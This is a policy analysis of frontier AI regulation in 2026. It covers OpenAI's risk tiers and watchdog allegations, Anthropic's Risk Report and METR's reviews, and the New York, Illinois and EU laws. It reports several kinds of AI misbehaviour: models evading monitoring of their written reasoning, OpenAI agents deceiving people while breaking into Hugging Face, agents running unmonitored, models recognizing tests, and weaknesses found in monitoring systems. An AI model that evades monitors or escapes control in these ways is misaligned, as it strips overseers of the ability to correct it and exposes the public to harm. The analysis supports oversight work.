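SB 53 depends on outsiders reading what developers publish and noticing problems. Two cases from 2026 show how much outsiders can check. A watchdog group compared OpenAI's system cards with the framework the company had written to comply with the law, and alleged violations. Anthropic argued in a long report that catastrophic risk from its models was low, and outside researchers who could read the internal version reviewed the argument.

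### OpenAI's risk categories and tiers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk: cyber offense, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means influencing people on a large scale, for example to swing an election. Loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. For three of the categories, OpenAI describes three tiers of increasing capability.

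| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Helps about as much as public resources do, or assists with known methods of attack | Lets small groups do much more, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
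| Weapons | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat by itself using connected equipment |
| Loss of control | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Matches a human expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning | Outperforms the best experts, works alone for long periods, and may escape human control without monitors noticing |
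| Harmful manipulation | None set | None set | None set |

OpenAI describes its work on manipulation as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release. It also calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern AI that improves itself. The framework does not assign specific safeguards to individual tiers.

OpenAI still calls its voluntary Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and uses it to assess new models. That older policy may define catastrophic risk differently, and it applies regardless of how much computation a model took to train. A company can have sensible reasons to keep its evolving safety policy separate from its legal paperwork, but having two documents causes problems if the company follows one and the law requires it to follow the other.

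### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, first accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 in February 2026, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's policy called for safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the "high" level, and Midas said OpenAI appeared to have released it without those safeguards.

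OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the Preparedness Framework. It admitted that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the meaning in the safety report released with the model. On its reading, GPT-5.3-Codex did not need the extra safeguards. OpenAI may well have always meant this, but a duty to keep a promise does little to constrain a developer if it can settle what the promise means in the same document that announces the product.

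It is also unclear which of OpenAI's commitments were legally binding in February, because the company had not yet published its Frontier Governance Framework. If the Preparedness Framework was serving as the framework SB 53 requires in the meantime, breaking it could have violated the law. If it was not, OpenAI had arguably missed the law's 1 January deadline for publishing one.

The second set of allegations came in September. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that Midas alleged at least three violations during the year. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards assigned the model a tier in any of the four categories. Midas founder Tyler Johnston said companies were free to choose their own rules, but "once you've set the rules, you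 have to follow through".

OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it had complied. It said that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework and that the newer framework explained how its practices fit specific regulations.

OpenAI did not promise to publish a tier for every model, so the complaint about missing tiers is weaker than it first appears. The company wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and publishes "details" of its assessments in system cards or other reporting. It could not have assigned a tier for manipulation because it has not set any. For cyberattacks, OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, a rating that means the model can carry out advanced attacks by itself. The top cyber tier in the newer framework describes much the same ability, so readers lose little if that label is missing.

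Midas has a better case on loss of control. OpenAI states in the framework that it currently estimates how severe and how likely harm from loss of control would be, and that it tests models before release for signs that they have reached a new tier. According to Midas, the Preparedness Framework contains no equivalent assessment. If OpenAI did not assess the risk, it seems to have broken its own framework. If it assessed the risk but left out the results, it may have broken SB 53's requirement that transparency reports summarize such assessments.

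OpenAI could answer that it published relevant results under a different heading. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that the models could evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions, mostly in tests where researchers instructed them to try. The danger seemed largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

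These results make the missing tier more noticeable. OpenAI's definition of Tier 2 for loss of control includes an ability to evade that kind of monitoring. It also requires the model to evade detection reliably and across several kinds of test, so Astra may not have reached Tier 2. But two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, outsiders have to guess at the company's view.

No authority is known to have ruled on any of these allegations as of early December 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November lawsuit relies on older laws. Midas can publicize a possible violation of SB 53 but cannot itself sue for the penalties.

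Even so, a small nonprofit with no inside access found a specific gap by comparing public documents. How often outsiders can do this depends on what the company promised, as a few of OpenAI's commitments show.

| OpenAI's commitment | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| Publish material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days | Yes, by comparing versions |
| Publish details of its assessments when a model launches | Partly. A missing category is visible, but "details" could mean one sentence. |
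| Review the framework at least every 12 months | Only if OpenAI announces the review |
| Write down why a model's risks are acceptable | Only if OpenAI publishes the explanation, which it does not clearly promise to do |
| Withhold a model if the remaining risk is above acceptable levels | No, because OpenAI does not define an acceptable level |

The last commitment matters most for public safety and is the hardest to check. A court could order OpenAI to hand over its internal assessment, but the court would have to decide whether the company had violated a standard it never specified.

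### Anthropic's case that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) attempts a complete argument about how dangerous the company's models are, which OpenAI's system cards do not attempt. Anthropic published it on 14 August under its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The report covers models up to 15 July and discusses misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend), automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

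Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) attributes the change to recent cyberattacks that Anthropic's models carried out during internal tests.

The report also contained bad news that the public could hardly have learned otherwise. Anthropic disclosed that its staff were heavily using an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than its best public one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also admitted to a lapse in the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons, which lasted about eleven months and ended in April 2026. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists further admissions, including a case in which agents with access to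 sensitive resources ran unmonitored and unrestricted.

The filter lapse would probably not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53 unless someone had been hurt. If Anthropic promised those filters for all users in its legal framework, the lapse in the months after 1 January could count as a failure to follow that framework. Outsiders still could not have learned of the lapse until Anthropic disclosed it.

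Anthropic's argument on misalignment consists of eight claims. Four concern the model's aims: misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm, hidden and severe misalignment that affects the model's behavior everywhere is very unlikely, misalignment that appears only in some situations should do little harm, and nobody is likely to have built in misalignment on purpose. Another claim is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Two claims concern whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe, and the remaining one is that Anthropic has considered the important dangers.

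A simplified calculation shows how the main parts fit together. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, a 1 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe covertly, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would then fail. These numbers are invented:

- 0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000.
- If a better model had a 50 percent chance of being capable enough: 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.025, or 1 in 40.

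The risk rises fiftyfold even though the model is no more likely to be misaligned and the safeguards are no worse. An argument that relies mainly on a model's limits must therefore be made again for each more capable model, and it will eventually stop working.

Another weakness of the claim about hidden misalignment is that it relies on combining four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which Anthropic deliberately designed training to produce bad behavior, an examination of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of those models. From each kind alone, Anthropic concludes only that hidden misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but from all four together it concludes that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely".

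That is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence are independent, but they may not be. For example, if models can recognize when they are being tested, Anthropic may have misjudged both its current models and the earlier ones it uses for reassurance. The company lists this kind of awareness among the limitations of its assessment.

### METR's review of the misalignment argument

On 20 October, three researchers at METR, the nonprofit that had also investigated the Hugging Face breach, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and had no broader access to the company. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and its comments led to only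 minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

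This last criticism is the most serious. If Anthropic's assessment would also have rated a considerably more dangerous model "low," readers learn little from the rating, even if it is correct. Readers can accept METR's judgment that the July models were probably not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and still doubt that the same methods would give adequate warning about their successors.

METR's reviewers saw some evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public version, including examples that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring is one of the safeguards meant to catch a misaligned model, so a careful reader of the public version would have judged that part of the argument too favorably. Not every redaction makes a company look better, but readers cannot tell which ones do without seeing the redacted material.

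In a separate exercise, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents, and discovered several new vulnerabilities. No reader could have found these from a description of the systems either, however detailed.

### Disagreements about automated research

The second danger in Anthropic's report is that AI could greatly speed up AI research, leaving people less time to notice and correct problems. This risk is hard to assess because much of the evidence concerns how a company's own staff work.

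Anthropic's February report relied partly on a staff survey about how useful its models were. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and found that the survey was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and its wording could skew the results. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic focused on AI fully automating research and overlooked how much AI could speed up research before then.

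METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from the February models was very low, largely because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, including METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the report to go on, so its agreement gives little reason for confidence in Anthropic's next assessment.

In August, Anthropic's early warning threshold was a doubling in the pace of progress compared with the rate before AI began to speed up research. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic judged it had not crossed this threshold but was less confident in that assessment. The company had changed its threshold for automated research since the previous report.

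In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again accepted the conclusion about catastrophic risk but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold by 15 July. This disagreement would be hard to settle with public evidence, because a company can't directly measure "the pace of progress". People can reasonably disagree about what to count as progress and how fast it would have been without AI.

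For this review, Anthropic gave METR extensive non-public data, and METR published a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so even readers with full access might not have agreed on what it meant.

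Anthropic's explanation for the redactions is plausible. Publishing details of its methods could increase the risk being assessed if those details helped competitors advance faster. But the redactions also protect Anthropic commercially, and outsiders cannot tell how much was redacted for each reason.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) acknowledges that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it is giving METR access similar to an employee's and letting METR publish evidence and conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and it thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

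The arrangement is clearly better than having readers trust a redacted report, but they must trust the evaluator instead. Anthropic began it voluntarily, so it also depends on the company's continued cooperation. A developer with worse practices could choose not to invite an evaluator.

### Comparing companies

These two cases cannot show how common such problems are across the industry. Most broader efforts don't measure whether companies keep their promises. In December 2025, METR updated a comparison of developers' published safety policies, focusing on their common elements. Two companies can have similar policies even if only one follows its own.

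The transparency index that the governor's working group cited measures how much companies disclose, so a company could improve its score by accurately describing poor safety practices. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the study of agents used inside four developers, came closer to studying conduct, but it covered only one month and did not measure whether the companies complied with their own frameworks.

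The Midas Project comes closest to tracking compliance. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dashboard that records changes to companies' safety policies and alleged violations. The group reports a "consistent pattern" in which companies set aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

Midas's examples support the claim that this happens, but they don't show how often companies keep their promises. Breaking five of ten checkable promises would be a much worse record than breaking five of five hundred. A fair comparison would also have to count the promises that outsiders can't check, because otherwise the company with the vaguest promises might look like the most honest.

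### The incentive to promise less and look less closely

OpenAI ran into trouble over loss-of-control risk partly because its framework was specific. If the company had left out the tiers and the statement that it estimates this risk, Midas would have had much less to compare with the system cards. A competitor that does the same work but promises less faces less legal risk.

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode accuses Anthropic of responding to this incentive. Calvin argues that the company was the first to write a weaker compliance framework alongside its voluntary policy, and that this framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. He also objects that the latest voluntary policy drops Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control.

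Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility, according to Mowshowitz's summary. He also replied that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. The flexibility argument has some merit, because a promise to run a particular test may be useless a year later. It is less convincing as a reason to leave internal deployment without binding rules, if Calvin's description is right. Anthropic used Model 2 heavily inside the company and had no plans to release it.

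Arnold and Llerena point out that a company also has an incentive to skip risk assessments or make them less rigorous if it has to report only their findings and the law sets no minimum for the assessments.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer finds that it can, it will spend $50 million on safeguards and delay. Thorough tests would detect the ability 90 percent of the time, and quick tests 40 percent.

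| | Thorough tests | Quick tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of safeguards and delay | 0.20 × 0.90 × $50 million = $9 million | 0.20 × 0.40 × $50 million = $4 million |
| Chance of releasing a dangerous model without the safeguards | 0.20 × 0.10 = 2 percent | 0.20 × 0.60 = 12 percent |

Quick tests save the developer an average of $5 million on top of their lower running costs. They also make the developer six times as likely to release a dangerous model without protection, but most of the victims of an attack would be people outside the company. Liability, reputation and the consciences of staff give developers reasons to test more thoroughly. Anthropic's willingness to publish embarrassing findings and OpenAI's decision to give Astra its highest cyber rating suggest that these pressures have some effect. The pressures are likely to be weakest at the companies whose risks the public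 most needs to know about.

The calculation would change if the law required developers to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever they could not rule this out. A company with weak tests would then have to pay for the safeguards every time. Good tests would save it the $50 million whenever they cleared a harmless model, which could be up to 80 percent of the time in this example. SB 53 contains no such rule. OpenAI says in its framework that it has sometimes treated models this way, even without direct evidence that they had crossed a threshold, but it does not commit to doing so.

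Someone would still have to decide which tests are good enough to rule out a danger, because otherwise a developer could run an easy test and declare the model harmless. Arnold and Llerena therefore recommend minimum requirements for assessments. They also favor reporting at regular intervals, and cite an argument from METR and similar organizations that tying an assessment to a release encourages a company to rush it in the weeks before launch. A fixed schedule would remove that pressure and also cover models like Model 2 that the company never intends to release.

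## New York and Illinois: a regulator and independent audits

New York and Illinois took much of their frontier AI laws from California's SB 53, but each added to it. New York created an office to run its law and gave that office some power to write rules. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year. New York's legislature had originally also banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but it repealed that ban in March 2026.

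### The ban that New York passed and then repealed

New York lawmakers passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable ...". Deployment included a company's own use of the model as well as its release, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance. The ban would therefore have applied to a developer that used a dangerous model only in-house, for example to write software.

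The developer also had to add appropriate safeguards against unreasonable risk and keep test records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. These requirements resembled those in SB 1047, the bill Newsom had vetoed. But SB 1047 listed factors for a court to consider, such as the quality of the developer's safety protocol, while New York's text left the meaning of "unreasonable" entirely to the judge.

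Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on 19 December 2025, although she and legislative leaders had already agreed to change it (Loring, 2026, *New York's RAISE Act*). She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It repealed and replaced the whole 2025 article.

| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
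|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban |
| Safeguards | Must be appropriate to prevent unreasonable risk | Whatever the developer's own framework promises |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computation for training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Small models trained on a larger model's output | Covered if the computation cost over $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
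| Incidents to report | Include failed controls and unrequested behavior, even if nobody is hurt | California's four categories |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Yes | Not under this act |
| Specialist regulator | None | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

Because the threshold changed, a startup that had spent $2 billion on training but earned little now has only the light duties, whereas the 2025 text would have imposed the full set. But the amended act also extends basic transparency reports and incident reporting to every frontier developer, whatever it has spent or earned.

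Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the main changes as a narrower scope, lower penalties and a later start, and describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact. Its description of the transparency requirements is fair, but its list omits the biggest change, the removal of the ban.

Hochul followed California for consistency. In Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she describes the law as creating "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Consistency explains the shared definitions and paperwork better than it explains the loss of the ban on unreasonable risk, because a company can comply with such a ban without filling in different forms for each state. A better argument for dropping the ban is that developers usually release a model across the whole country at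 once, so a New York judge could have held up a national release under a standard that no other state had adopted.

On a literal reading, New York's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases was in force for about a week. The 2025 text, which contained the ban, was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, or about 19 March, and she did not sign the replacement until 27 March.

### What the new office can do

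New York put its AI regulator, the office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), inside the department that supervises banks and insurers. In September 2026, DIGIT got its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He will oversee the law as deputy director. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

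DIGIT must review the incident reports that developers send it. Large developers must also send it summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on a different schedule if the office agrees to one (amended act, New York State Senate's copy). The office can pass both kinds of report to other government bodies, and from January 2028 it must publish yearly findings and recommend changes to the law. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that the office could share confidential reports with other states through a platform that financial regulators already use.

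The office's most useful power is probably rulemaking. It can adopt rules to implement the act and consider requiring developers to report or publish more. The statute's examples include information about what happened after a critical safety incident. Any SB 53 report on the Hugging Face breach could have omitted how long OpenAI took to detect the attack and whether its monitoring was adequate. DIGIT could require New York's reports to cover both without new legislation, which is close to what Arnold and Llerena recommend.

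The office probably cannot use this power to decide how safe a model must be. Its rules must implement the act, and the act no longer contains a safety standard. Hochul said in September that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems. A rule requiring a kill switch would be hard to justify as a reporting or publication requirement, so New York would probably need another law to impose one. The act also gives the office no express power to inspect a developer's tests.

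New York State Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, proposed such a law in May 2026. His bill would require the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028, "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year in light of new incidents and research. This would restore part of what the legislature had just repealed, except that an agency would define unreasonable risk in advance instead of a court afterwards. The bill was in committee in June, according to the State Senate's website.

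### Deadlines, registration and penalties

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Axios mentions only the first trigger, under which a company could delay its report by investigating slowly. The act does not specify that the earlier date applies, so a developer might argue that it can choose. Illinois avoids this problem by starting its 72 hours at reasonable belief.

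A short deadline helps only if the event is reportable. New York now uses California's definition of an incident, so a breach like the one at Hugging Face would lead to the same dispute over whether the agents' deception had demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk. The 2025 text would have made a report much more likely. It covered the critical failure of a technical control, and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. It might even have covered the unauthorized internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in May.

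Large frontier developers must register with DIGIT by 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. The registration portal opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Each company must name its main owners and a contact person, and pay a share of the office's costs. The office will publish a list of registered companies, so outsiders will be able to see which companies consider themselves covered.

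A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without registering. This is a little like licensing, but the act does not let the office refuse registration for safety reasons. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day.

For other violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about half an hour. Even the original 2025 maximum of $30 million was small for a company of that size, equal to a little over five hours of revenue. Losing court orders probably matters more, since a judge could have ordered a company to stop. The attorney general can still seek such orders under other laws, as California's attorney general did against OpenAI.

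### Illinois's SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the date as 7 July, but the Daily Herald says he signed it on Monday, which was the 6th. The newspaper also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the state House unanimously and drew only five votes against it in the Senate.

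The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its two most demanding duties start a year later.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Registration, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, summaries of internal-use risk, the ban on misleading statements, and whistleblower protections |
| 1 January 2028 | The written framework and the yearly audit |
| 1 January 2029 | The state's yearly public report on incidents |

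A company that becomes a large frontier developer after 2027 has 90 days before the audit requirement applies. The later start for frameworks makes little practical difference, since these companies already need a framework in California. The later start for audits means the public may not see a result until late 2028 or 2029, because the act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

Illinois also protects more employees who warn of danger. Its general whistleblower law already covers any employee who tells a government agency, in good faith, about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In LawAI's example, an engineer cannot tell whether a flaw would kill 49 people or 51. In Illinois, the engineer would not need to work that out before reporting the flaw. The Illinois General Assembly also barred cities from regulating frontier models.

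### What the auditor checks

Each large frontier developer will choose its own auditor. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment must not depend on the result.

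The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them at the developer's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. The act guarantees access to "materials" but does not expressly mention interviewing staff or testing a model, so an auditor might be able to read a test's results but not rerun the test. The METR employee who attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems found vulnerabilities that documents alone would not have revealed.

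The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must include the auditor's methods, the names of the people involved and their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs it to certify the results.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy and can request access only to a redacted version. The act exempts unredacted audit reports from public records requests, so lawmakers seem to have expected the state to obtain some, perhaps through a lawsuit. Skipping the audit carries the same fines as violating the framework, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

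Law firms disagree about what the audit covers. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as checking compliance with the act's framework requirements, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, describes it as checking compliance with the act's obligations in general. The act requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", meaning Section 10, which includes the framework and several related duties, but not all of the act's obligations.

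| Duty under the Illinois act | Does the audit cover it? |
|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a framework | Yes |
| Publish transparency reports | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risk | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Not directly, but the framework must describe how the company responds to incidents |
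| Register with the state | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | No |
| Keep catastrophic risk below some level | No, because the act contains no such duty |

Illinois may have left incident reporting out of its audit requirement by accident. The state will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own only if the federal law requires audits of both incident reporting and risk assessment. If the omission was deliberate, lawmakers were requiring more of a federal audit than of the state's own.

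Levi and colleagues also give New York's thresholds as 100 casualties and $100 million in computation costs. Those figures come from the repealed 2025 text.

### A weak framework that a company follows perfectly

Suppose a company promises in its framework to give each new model a 50-question multiple-choice quiz on biology. If the model gets every answer right, a committee will consider extra safeguards. Otherwise, the company will treat the risk as acceptable. Its next model gets 48 answers right, and the company releases it with no safeguards against biological misuse. But the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous virus, and a virologist could have discovered this with an afternoon of testing.

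| What the auditor asks | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Does the framework address all ten required topics? | Yes, briefly |
| Did the company run its test? | Yes, and it kept the records |
| Did it apply its own threshold? | Yes. The threshold was 50, and the model scored 48. |
| Did it publish an accurate summary? | Yes, on the day of release |
| Did someone senior have the authority to enforce the framework? | Yes |
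| Can the model help a novice grow a dangerous virus? | The audit does not require an answer. |

The auditor would certify that the company had substantially complied, with no material deviations. The act calls for recommendations only on how to improve compliance, and this company already complies fully. The auditor could add that the quiz is useless but would not be required to.

Now suppose a competitor promises 40 tests, including a trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with the model's help. It adds strong safeguards but skips one test because a contractor is late. Its auditor may well report a material deviation. Anyone who compared the two published summaries would conclude that the first company was more careful.

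An auditor who failed the first company would be inventing a safety standard, because the act only requires the company to describe its approach and does not set a minimum. The company could also hire a different auditor the following year. The auditor could still cite the act's definition of a framework as a set of protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks, since a quiz that leads to no safeguards arguably does none of these. The auditor could also cite the requirement that the framework address how the company incorporates industry best practices.

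The problem comes more from the rest of the law than from the audit itself. The March 2025 first draft of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had an audit requirement worded almost the same as Illinois's, including the phrase "the requirements of this section". In New York's draft, that section also required developers to add appropriate safeguards and banned them from releasing unreasonably dangerous models. An auditor would have had to judge whether the quiz company had met those requirements, and could hardly have certified that it had. New York's lawmakers removed the audit before they passed the bill in June 2025, and removed the ban the following March. Illinois then adopted an audit without the ban.

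Gounardes's bill suggests another fix, which is to have a regulator set minimum standards for frameworks. An auditor could then fail a company whose only biological test was a quiz. So far, neither New York nor Illinois has both minimum standards and audits.

Compliance audits could still have caught some of the problems of 2026. The Midas Project could not tell whether OpenAI had failed to assess loss-of-control risk for its latest models or had assessed it and left out the result. An auditor with access to the internal documents could find out. An auditor who checked whether Anthropic's filters against biological misuse were running might have noticed a lapse of about eleven months, provided the company had promised those filters in its framework. But a yearly audit could have missed the lapse for most of that time.

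### Finding independent and competent auditors

An auditor that depends on a developer for fees has a reason to be lenient. Illinois prohibits payment that depends on the outcome, but it does not stop a company from replacing a strict auditor with a more lenient one or require companies to change auditors after a few years. METR acknowledged a similar pressure over its Hugging Face report, even though it took no payment. A legal requirement removes part of that pressure because a company must now let an auditor in, though it can still choose which one.

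Government regulators inspect the firms that audit public companies, but the Illinois act assigns nobody to inspect AI auditors. This difference weakens the usual defense of letting AI developers choose and pay their auditors, which is that companies also choose and pay the accountants who audit their finances. The act does give AI auditors some reasons to be honest, since they must sign their work and explain their methods in a report that the public can read, at least in part. But a state official who suspected that an auditor was too lenient would start with a redacted report and have no right under the act to see the auditor's notes.

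The rule on financial interests also has a gap, because it applies to the auditing firm but not to its individual staff, whose conflicts the firm only has to disclose. On that reading, a former OpenAI employee who still owned shares in the company could help audit it, as long as the report mentioned the shares. A strict ban would make qualified auditors harder to find, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for the companies that build them.

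There may not be enough competent auditors. Commenters warned Newsom's working group in 2025 that there were few qualified evaluators. The delay until 2028 gives firms time to hire and train people, and an accounting firm could qualify by bringing in outside specialists. Morrison Foerster advises developers to start looking for auditors before then, and Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit.

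The shortage is also less serious for Illinois's audits than for assessments of whether a model is safe. A competent auditor with no training in virology can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and reported the scores accurately. Judging whether those were the right tests takes much rarer expertise, but Illinois's audits don't require that judgment.

The lack of agreed standards is a bigger problem. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but "generally accepted auditing standards" is a term from financial accounting. Those standards cover planning an audit, gathering evidence and staying independent. They do not specify how many skipped safety tests add up to a material deviation, or how to judge whether a company that promises "appropriate" safeguards has kept its word, so two honest auditors could disagree about the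 same records.

One reply is that standards often develop through practice, and nobody will write good ones until auditors have done the work a few times. Publishing the auditors' methods, as Illinois requires, should help them learn from each other. This is reasonable, but it means the first few years of audits may be hard to compare, and developers and the auditors they pay will largely shape what counts as a normal audit.

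A state can also write the standards itself. California adopted laws on AI audits in September 2026, and the governor's office calls them the first in the country to set standards for outside audits and assessments, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Illinois can still claim to be the first state to require audits of frontier developers, since it did so without writing detailed standards. An Illinois auditor could treat California's standards as evidence of best practice where they fit a frontier developer's work. Common rules on evidence and conflicts of interest would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. But they would not change the outcome for the company with the biology quiz unless they also specified which tests a developer must run and what it must do about the results.

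## The European Union: risk disclosure with a duty to mitigate

The EU's AI Act goes further than the American laws by requiring developers of the most capable models to reduce the large-scale risks they find and to be able to justify any remaining risk to a regulator. The regulator is the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Developers still propose the test for how much risk is acceptable, and most of what they disclose goes to the AI Office rather than the public.

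### What counts as a systemic risk

These duties apply to general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the main provision, a systemic risk has three features:

- It comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities", which are abilities at least as strong as those of the leading models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
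- It can spread widely through the companies and products that build on the model.

The definition sets no minimum number of deaths, does not limit the harm to a single incident, and does not restrict the ways the harm can occur to a fixed list.

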